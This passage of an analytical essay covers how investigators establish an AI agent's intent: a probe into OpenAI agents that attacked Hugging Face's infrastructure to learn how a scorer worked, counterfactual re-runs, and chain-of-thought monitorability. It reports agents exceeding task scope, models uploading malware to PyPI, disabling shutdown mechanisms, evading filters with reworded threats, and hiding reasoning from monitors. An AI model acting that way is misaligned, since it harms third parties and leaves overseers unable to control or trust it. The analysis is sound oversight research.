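| No use of the main model involved | Ruled out tests of how it would act under other conditions |
| OpenAI's right to remove non-public information | Restricted the public report to thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, against more than 100 in the private one |

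OpenAI was also helpful in some respects. It invited the investigators for two days, then twice asked them back to look at more data. Nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth. It said the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment apart from the API credits.

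Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, criticized the narrow dates, telling the newspaper that the investigation covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably reveals more about how serious the incident was. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published at the same time, covers the full two months, though in less depth. The investigators' remit did not include checking its claims.

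Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, objected to the secrecy. She pointed out that outside experts can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect. This is a good argument against using commercial secrecy to refuse all access. It is less useful for deciding what to publish, since an inspector can see everything and still agree to keep some of it confidential.

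METR had already addressed the concern about its independence in a footnote to the report. It acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive conclusions and thinks the exercise set a strong precedent. Readers cannot tell which passages were affected. They can probably trust the factual findings more than the tone or emphasis, which the investigators revised in places after feedback from OpenAI.

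The investigation also fell short of what METR had recommended in late July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, to establish what the agents had done and what in their training had led to it. The August report explains much of what the agents did but doesn't address the role of their training.

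On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Some of the terms are clearer than those in August, though the assessments are not investigations of a past incident. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

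Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this still falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's main examples come from the assessors' own announcements. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what those staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

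## What it means for an agent to intend something, and how re-running it tests this

METR and Redwood's investigators could read what OpenAI's agents wrote before they attacked Hugging Face, but they couldn't re-run the main model to find out what would have changed its behavior. In the rent case, the transcript likewise wouldn't show a judge whether the agent reworded its letter to comply with the rule or to get past it. Re-running the agent can help, but the investigator first has to decide what to test, because "intent" can mean several things.

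### Cause, foresight, purpose and knowledge of wrongdoing

| | Question in the rent case | Re-run that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Would the letter have gone out if the agent had read the payment correctly? | Make the payment entry clearer |
| Foresight | Did the agent expect the letter to frighten the tenant? | Stop before the letter and ask the model what will follow |
| Purpose | Did the agent threaten her in order to achieve something, and what? | Make that result certain in advance |
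| Knowledge of wrongdoing | Did the agent understand that the rule also covered the second letter? | Make the refusal clearer |

An agent can cause and foresee a harm without aiming for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, foreseeing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Destroying the car wasn't his purpose. Lawyers call purpose direct intent, and use indirect intent for side effects that a person knew were almost certain. An agent can also intend something without knowing that it is wrong. For example, it could set out to frighten a tenant while believing that the association allows it.

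The deployer and the developer also have intentions. If a manager wrote standing instructions designed to scare tenants, scaring them was the manager's purpose, whatever the model was doing. A developer might release a model knowing from its tests that the model tends to work around refusals, which is foresight without purpose. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent deceived people although nobody had told it to, so an agent's apparent purpose isn't good evidence of its deployer's.

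Investigators have to look for human intentions in the usual evidence, such as emails and instructions, but re-running the agent can still show how much a person's words contributed. They could restart Luna, the shop-managing agent, just before the Andon Labs employee's leading question, substitute a neutral question, and count how often Luna still recommends dismissal.

### Two formal definitions

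Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. They describe the agent by the probabilities it assigns to possible outcomes and by a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for the agent. They assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

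Ward and colleagues build on this. In their definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the outcome too. Let $a$ be the action taken, $a'$ an alternative, $U$ the agent's utility, and $Y_a$ the value that outcome $Y$ takes under $a$. In simplified form, the agent intended $Y_a$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \le \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\; Y = Y_a]$$

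Suppose an agent believes a tenant owes rent and can send either a threat or a polite reminder. It assigns a value of 10 to payment and −1 to sending a threat. It expects a threat to produce payment 60% of the time and a reminder 30%. The threat is then worth $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$ and the reminder 3, so the agent sends the threat. If payment were as likely after a reminder as after a threat, the reminder would be worth 6 and the agent would send that instead. This change in its choice shows that it intended the payment when it sent the threat.

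Whether the agent also intended to frighten the tenant depends on how it expected the threat to work, which the letter itself may not show. If it expected the tenant to pay because the letter set a deadline, the reminder would still be worth 3 even if the tenant were guaranteed to be frightened. The agent would still send the threat, so the fear was a side effect. If it expected the tenant to pay out of fear, guaranteed fear would make the reminder worth 6, so the agent intended the fear as a means to payment.

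Testing one outcome at a time can fail when an agent has several reasons for acting. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would therefore imply that he intended neither. Both papers instead test outcomes as a group, and require the group to be as small as possible to exclude side effects.

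The two papers disagree about when an agent intends a particular result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner roughly require an intended result to be the best one available. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a video recommender that benefits whenever the user keeps watching. The best result for it is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Under the older definition, the case where the user is asleep is the only one in which the recommender intends the user to watch, which is backwards. Ward and colleagues count a result as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference to it.

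Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define blame separately from intention, which is useful for judging the clerk. Let $\delta$ be how much likelier the action made the bad outcome than the alternative would have, $c$ the extra cost of the alternative, and $N$ a number larger than any such cost. The degree of blame relative to that alternative is

$$\delta \times \frac{N - c}{N}$$

Suppose approving the letter unread made the error certain to go out, and opening the account would have cut the risk to 10%, so $\delta = 0.9$. With $N = 10$ and a cost of 1 for checking, her blame is 0.81. If she had ninety letters to approve in ten minutes and checking would have cost her 8, her blame falls to 0.18. The numbers are arbitrary, but the comparison seems right. She also can't use her trust in the agent as an excuse if the association had warned her not to trust it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that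 a doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug should be judged by the probabilities he would have held if he had read them.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Nobody can look up a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test: an observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test matches their definition of intention for a system that always acts optimally and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4, the model they tested, came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but concede that it's unclear how far language models meet them.

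In one demonstration, GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple". By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. A sentence that makes an outcome certain also gives the model new information, so an investigator has to separate the two effects.

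The best argument for testing intent is that the right response depends on it. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that has put a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or merely confused, and each case requires a different response. If the rent agent was confused by "CR", the association can change how the account displays payments. If it was looking for a way around the rule, a clearer display would remove only one opportunity to do so.

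### The argument that law should ignore an agent's intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law doesn't need this inquiry. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company might escape liability by giving a task to software that has no intentions. They propose that the law presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and that it hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard such as reasonable care.

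Under this approach, the tenant could argue that a reasonable association would have displayed the rent account on the approval screen, and that a reasonable developer would have tested the model on ordinary account entries. She wouldn't need to prove anything about the agent's purpose.

In their strongest argument, they say the best justification for considering a person's actual state of mind in law is that it protects human liberty, since people who feared liability for honest mistakes would avoid lawful and valuable activity. The US Supreme Court gave this reason in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats. Software has no liberty to protect and isn't deterred by fear of being sued. Its users can be deterred, but they would only have to take reasonable care, as they do in many other activities.

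By contrast, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. Gervais and Nay don't think treating conduct as intentional requires making AI systems legal persons.

Ayres and Balkin have the better case on compensating the tenant, because she shouldn't have to pay for hundreds of re-runs to recover her losses. But presuming that the agent intended every foreseeable consequence removes the distinction between a means and a side effect, which the association needs to decide whether to keep using the model.

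### Re-running an agent, step by step

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They call for an experiment instead. In the rent case it would go as follows:

1. The investigator picks a moment, here just after the account tool has returned "620.00 CR" and before the model responds.
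2. They restore everything that could affect the next step, including the model version, its settings, its full input, and the files and tools available. A substitute letter tool returns the usual replies but posts nothing.
3. They run this version unedited, to check that it behaves like the original run.
4. They make a second version with one change. The entry now reads "620.00 payment received, nothing owed", and any later query to the account returns the same wording.
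5. They run each version many times, because the same input can produce different outputs.
6. They compare how often the agent sends an arrears notice.

The correction in step 4 belongs in the tool's result, where the original entry was, because the apparent source of a statement can change how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false statement when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought.

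*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses the same procedure to score diagnoses of failed runs. The diagnosing model names one step and a replacement action. The environment returns to its state just before that step, the replacement runs, and the agent continues alone. The score is the share of repeated replays in which the agent completes its task. Such experiments are still unusual. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders examine 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other found only three.

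Suppose the agent sends the notice in 82 of 100 runs with the entry it originally misread, and in 6 of 100 with the corrected entry. The difference is 76 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{100}} \approx 0.045$$

The 95% confidence interval is therefore $0.76 \pm 1.96 \times 0.045$, or about 67 to 85 points. Chance does not plausibly explain a difference this large.

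Given this result, the ambiguous entry was very probably a cause of the tenant's own letter. If correcting the entry never triggers a notice that would not otherwise have gone out, then about 6 of the 82 notices would have gone out even with the correction, and the other 76 (93%) depended on the ambiguous entry. If correcting it sometimes does trigger such a notice, the share that depended on the ambiguous entry is even higher.

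This is evidence of what caused the letter, but not of its purpose. An agent that wanted to frighten tenants into paying and one that wanted to inform them politely of a debt would both have stopped once they learned that the tenant owed nothing. The correction removes the reason to send any letter, so the re-run can't show which of these purposes the agent had.

### A re-run that tests purpose

To test purpose, the investigator leaves the supposed debt in place and starts the re-runs after the refusal. The investigator now measures how often the agent's next letter warns the tenant that she could lose her home. The stand-in tools should also let the agent ask a housing officer for approval, so that it has a legitimate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

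| Version | Change to the refusal message | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | How often the threat appears by default |
| B | Adds that a housing officer has already written to the tenant about a repair | Whether mentioning an officer changes the letter |
| C | Adds that a housing officer has already warned the tenant that she could lose her home | Whether delivering that warning was the purpose |
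| D | States that no letter may warn of losing the home, in any wording, without an officer's approval | Whether the agent misunderstood the rule |

If delivering the warning was the agent's purpose, the threat should be much rarer in version C than in version B, because in C an officer has already delivered the warning. If the threat is standard wording that the model attaches to arrears letters, the two rates should be similar. The comparison has to be with B because merely mentioning an officer might make the agent more cautious, as mentioning C-4 did with GPT-4.

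Version D comes closest to answering the judge's question. It makes the written rule stricter but leaves the filter that enforces it unchanged. An agent that had taken the first refusal as a correction should now drop the threat or ask for approval. An agent that keeps the threat and finds wording the filter misses is breaking a rule it has just received in plain terms. That would be fairly strong evidence that the agent is willing to get around rules, but weaker evidence about the original run, where the rule was less clear.

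Clarifying instructions has previously shown that apparent self-preservation in models was confusion about priorities. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, even after an instruction not to. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and they stopped disabling the mechanism when the instructions gave priority to the shutdown.

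An investigator can test only the explanations they have thought of, so *Model Incrimination* starts by generating hypotheses about the cause. It also offers six test environments for practising such investigations. Anthropic has automated much of the process with CHIVE, which finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts and tests explanations by editing the prompt. The system has run thousands of investigations. Anthropic treats the measured effect of each edit as reliable, but doesn't assume that the accompanying explanation is true, even when it is compelling.

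### Re-runs from real incidents

Anthropic has also re-run its models from separate incidents, outside the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which they broke into real companies' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In one exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and 15 systems installed it.

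Anthropic first reported in July that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had often written that they believed this. Anthropic then restarted them from various points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw, a method it calls resampling.

| Model | Change or repeat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the systems were real | More acknowledgement of possible harm, but little change in its actions |
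| Mythos 5 | Unambiguous evidence that they were real | It stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead much less often |
| Internal research model | Repeated runs from points in the transcript | It usually continued, though it had stopped in the actual incident |

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have made it attack less often. They barely did, so its stated belief probably had little effect on its actions. It did stop when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that it would continue as long as there was any doubt, not that it was set on causing harm. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased, and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

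The internal model's result shows that a single transcript can be misleading. In the actual incident, the model stopped after realising that the systems were real, but in most re-runs it continued the attack. Anthropic therefore thinks the good outcome may have been luck rather than good judgement.

Anthropic was testing its own models, so independent confirmation would be valuable. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. It also built an artificial version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do in a real one.

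### What can defeat a re-run

Missing context is the most likely problem for an ordinary deployer. If the housing association has only a summary of the model's reasoning, it can't restore the input that led to the second letter. An altered memory file or a change to the provider's hidden instructions would have the same effect. If 100 runs of the unedited version produce nothing like the original letter, something is probably missing, although the original could also have been a rare event.

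Random variation makes it difficult to repeat an agent's run exactly. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software usually picks one partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, the output can vary because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how the hardware divides the work. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word then depends on it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp caution that exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, and they couldn't achieve it on the one service they tried.

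Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another source of variation outside the model. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and replaced the model with a fixed program so that any difference had to come from elsewhere. The restored copies were identical to the saved states, but runs from them diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states didn't include the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, every run matched.

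The five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the faulty restoration. The final scores didn't change either. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would alter a real model's behaviour.

When a run can't be repeated exactly, an investigator can still compare frequencies if the variation affects both versions equally, but this takes many runs. With 100 runs of each version and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 770 runs of each. That many is practical for a letter. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so repeating them that often is impractical unless the investigator restarts them close to the decision being tested.

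Outside services change as well. By the time of the dispute, the rent account will contain later payments, so the investigator has to use the replies in the log. If the agent requests something in a re-run that it didn't request originally, the log has no reply and the investigator has to invent one. An edit to the transcript can also contradict the rest of the restored world. If the agent had already marked the tenant as a debtor in another system because of its misreading, correcting only the transcript would create a situation that could never have occurred.

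Investigators can't run the experiment without access to the model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. With access, the investigators could have tested their conclusion about the agents' interest in the scorer by restoring an agent to just before it joined the attack, giving it a full description of the scorer, and seeing whether it still joined. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most or all of the other agents, was available, but its behaviour would be only indirect evidence about HPIM.

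Restricting a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but deleting it would prevent investigators from re-running it. If the model is encrypted instead and someone keeps the key, investigators could later run it on an isolated system. A housing association that uses a provider's model can't keep a copy, so it would need a contract requiring the provider to preserve each version for at least as long as the association keeps its logs. Otherwise, the association may still have the transcript after the only model that could be used to test it is gone.

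In its July 2026 proposal for outside investigations, METR wants AI companies to preserve models, log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Investigators would reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and ask whether the agent would have done something worse under different conditions. They could also retrain models without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

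Re-running the rent agent might show that it tends to work around refusals, but only a retraining experiment could show whether the developer had rewarded it for doing so.

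## How far an agent's written reasoning reveals its intent

Re-running an agent takes money, time and access to the model, so most people who dispute an agent's action can rely only on what it wrote. Suppose the housing association holds the full chain of thought, and between the two drafts the model wrote: "Only an officer can announce proceedings. I'll send a reminder that explains the possible consequences." A judge would probably read this as an attempt to comply with the rule.

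An agent's written reasoning looks like a record of motive because it comes before the action and gives a reason for it. The model also processes this reasoning before it acts, so the reasoning can influence the action, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. But the action also depends on the rest of the input and on computation that never appears as text, so the model might have taken the same action without writing any reasoning.

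A chain of thought can be useful without being complete. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that it can't and shouldn't reflect every detail of the computation, and requires only that it reveal the key factors behind the answer. For the judge, the key factor is whether the model chose its new wording because the rule wouldn't catch it.

### Tests with planted hints

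Experimenters can't look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they introduce a known one. They add a hint to a question, find the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to newer models trained to reason at length. They counted how often the models disclosed using the hints and found that the models did not always do so.

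Whether a model mentions a hint may depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the model DeepSeek-R1, it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Logic puzzles are very different from arrears letters, but if agents behave similarly, the judge should be wary of treating silence about an influence as evidence that there was none. A gap in the rule would have helped the rent agent finish its task, so its reasoning might not mention the gap even if it influenced the agent.

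Raw counts of admissions can also be unfair to the model, because a model that would have given the hinted answer anyway has nothing to admit. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that corrects for this. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is at least

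$$R = \frac{0.80 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.75$$

If a monitor reading the reasoning attributes 45% of those answers to the hint, the score is $0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6$. The uncorrected 45% would understate how informative the reasoning was.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the question is reversed, and give a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

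Another method is to tamper with the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases the answer can't have depended on every written step. With access to the model, an investigator could delete the rent agent's sentence about the officer and see whether the second letter changes.

A more practical test is whether the reasoning helps a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness this way. A second model receives the first model's answer, with or without the reasoning behind it, and predicts the first model's answer to an altered question. The score is based on how much the reasoning improves the accuracy of these predictions. This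 is close to what the association needs, which is to know what the agent will do with the next tenant's account.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that outside researchers have evaluated 18 leading models, but no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness results. A deployer therefore usually can't look up how far to trust its model's reasoning.

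### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR researchers responded to the hint experiments in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is little evidence of what it would leave out on harder tasks. If an agent has to work through many steps to do something harmful, it needs the text as working memory, and a reader can follow the steps.

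OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, support this argument. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when a task required reasoning, Astra didn't seem able to hide that reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

But an agent that needs to write out some of its reasoning may still leave out the important part. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* claims to be the first work to demonstrate such failures. One possible cause is that an agent needs the text for only part of its task. For instance, it might have to write out a long calculation of a tenant's debt but choose a threatening tone without any written deliberation.

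The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. Astra could still do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in writing. UK AI Security Institute tests suggest that the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

The METR argument therefore helps little with the rent case, because a current model can add £620 to £620 and reword a letter without writing out its reasoning first. The argument is much more useful for the attack on Hugging Face, which took OpenAI's agents days of planning.

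### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acknowledged when it released Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there.

In the main tests, Astra performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The question might be whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps Astra took, or whether it cheated. OpenAI then compares the monitor's verdict with the known truth. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor detects (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of negative cases it clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

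$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags every run as cheating scores zero because it clears none of the honest runs.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
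| Actions only | Higher |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often left it empty or nearly empty. On two tests, the score stayed lower even when the reasoning was long. In one of these tests, which used health questions, the experimenters' change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change.

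A problem like the judge's arose in another test, which used coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas Sol more often described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate concealment. The rent agent's "reminder that explains the possible consequences" could likewise be a sincere description or a euphemism, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

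The higher score for actions only partly reflects greater openness. On some tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged more of what had influenced them. In another test, the experimenters had both models smuggle out confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid the figures more clumsily.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told not to reason about a history question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so the transcript didn't show how it reached the answer.

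Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. Even then, in a test of hidden sabotage, Astra almost never escaped a sensitive monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions. But in another test, simply telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. Deployers might therefore get less informative records if their instructions mention that someone reads the reasoning.

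Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's looped design, in which a model can repeat internal processing before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until no human could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still investigating what did.

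*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year, chains of thought will very probably be unable to serve the purpose OpenAI now uses them for. One decline between two models is weak evidence for such a firm date, but it's a good reason not to assume that results from older models still apply.

### How training can remove the sign but keep the behaviour

A developer that finds incriminating reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to write it. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) examines the danger of doing so.

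Suppose a developer trains a rent agent by giving it 1 point whenever a letter goes out and subtracting 2 points whenever its reasoning mentions getting around a rule. Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common.

| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Waits for an officer, so no letter goes out | 0 |
| Gets around the rule and writes that it is doing so | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Gets around the rule and writes nothing about it | 1 |

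The penalty was meant to discourage evasion, but the agent scores best by evading the rule without mentioning it in its reasoning. The developer would see the incriminating sentences disappear and might conclude that the problem had been solved. A judge reading the transcript later would see an innocent explanation and could not know that training had produced it.

Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning during training. If OpenAI is right, avoiding such pressure isn't enough to keep reasoning informative. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* discusses this decline alongside a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents.

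### When the deployer receives only a summary

A deployer that receives only a summary of the reasoning, as users of OpenAI's Codex do, has weaker evidence than these experimenters, who all read the chain of thought itself. A summary could shorten "the filter only checks for the word *proceedings*, so I'll avoid it" to "revising the letter to meet the requirements", which is not exactly false but omits the plan to evade the filter, the only part that matters to the judge.

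Outside evaluators can face the same restriction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had two days of access to Astra's chain of thought but none to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Before choosing a model, a deployer that expects disputes should find out whether it can obtain the full reasoning later, and for how long. If the full reasoning won't be available, the deployer should use the summary to decide which tool calls to examine, and not treat it as a statement of the agent's motive.

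### What OpenAI's agents wrote before attacking Hugging Face

METR and Redwood's investigators had the full chains of thought and other evidence to compare them with. The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

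These passages are good evidence that the agents recognised the limits of their task, because they match the instructions, which limited the agents to one specified flaw in the target software. Some agents also acted on their doubts. One decided not to take part in the attack. Another asked on the message board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be social engineering. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The search for statements about scope also covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

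An agent can mention a limit in its reasoning without treating it as a firm prohibition. In simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra considered the scope of its task in every run of a subset that the institute examined.

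The agents' purpose was harder to establish than their awareness of the rules. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked, and several facts besides the agents' stated reasons support this:

- **The agents could already produce the answers.** To pass, an agent had to submit a secret code, and within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to calculate it. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained improperly. Stealing answers would have gained them little, but knowing how the scorer worked could have helped them fool it.
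- **They were studying the scorer before the attack.** Some agents left behind scripts that would report to the board when the scorer checked their work. An agent's own run ended when it submitted its work, so the report could help only the others.
- **Their messages to one another fit the same aim.** By 10 July, most messages on the board concerned ways to trick the scorer.
- **One coordinator seemed to lose interest when its hopes failed.** It had asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test's target software. They found none, and it turned away from the attack. This resembles a test of purpose, but the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

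The first two points are the most persuasive because they depend on what the agents could do and did, rather than on how they explained it. The messages are weaker corroboration because the same models wrote them.

The figures for motive are less secure. AI agents working for the investigators labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. At least 86 agents therefore had both labels, so these counts can't show which reason mattered more. The investigators based their conclusion partly on a second analysis, which found that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

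The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and modest errors could change the result. Let $t$ be the true share of agents whose main motive was the scorer. Suppose, for illustration, that the analysis labelled 90% of those agents correctly but also gave the same label to 40% of the others. Then

$$0.60 = 0.90\,t + 0.40\,(1 - t), \quad \text{so } t = 0.40$$

The scorer would then have been the main motive for a minority. The real error rates are unknown. The two motives also overlap, because an agent might have wanted another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer had judged it.

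Some motives may rarely have appeared in the agents' written reasoning. Only 21 of the 100 sampled agents had a label for helping other agents. Yet agents generally shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked their own runs for experiments that could benefit only other agents. The sampled agents may have been less cooperative than the rest, or cooperation may have been so habitual that they seldom gave it as a reason. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain such a habit, but the researchers weren't allowed to investigate this.

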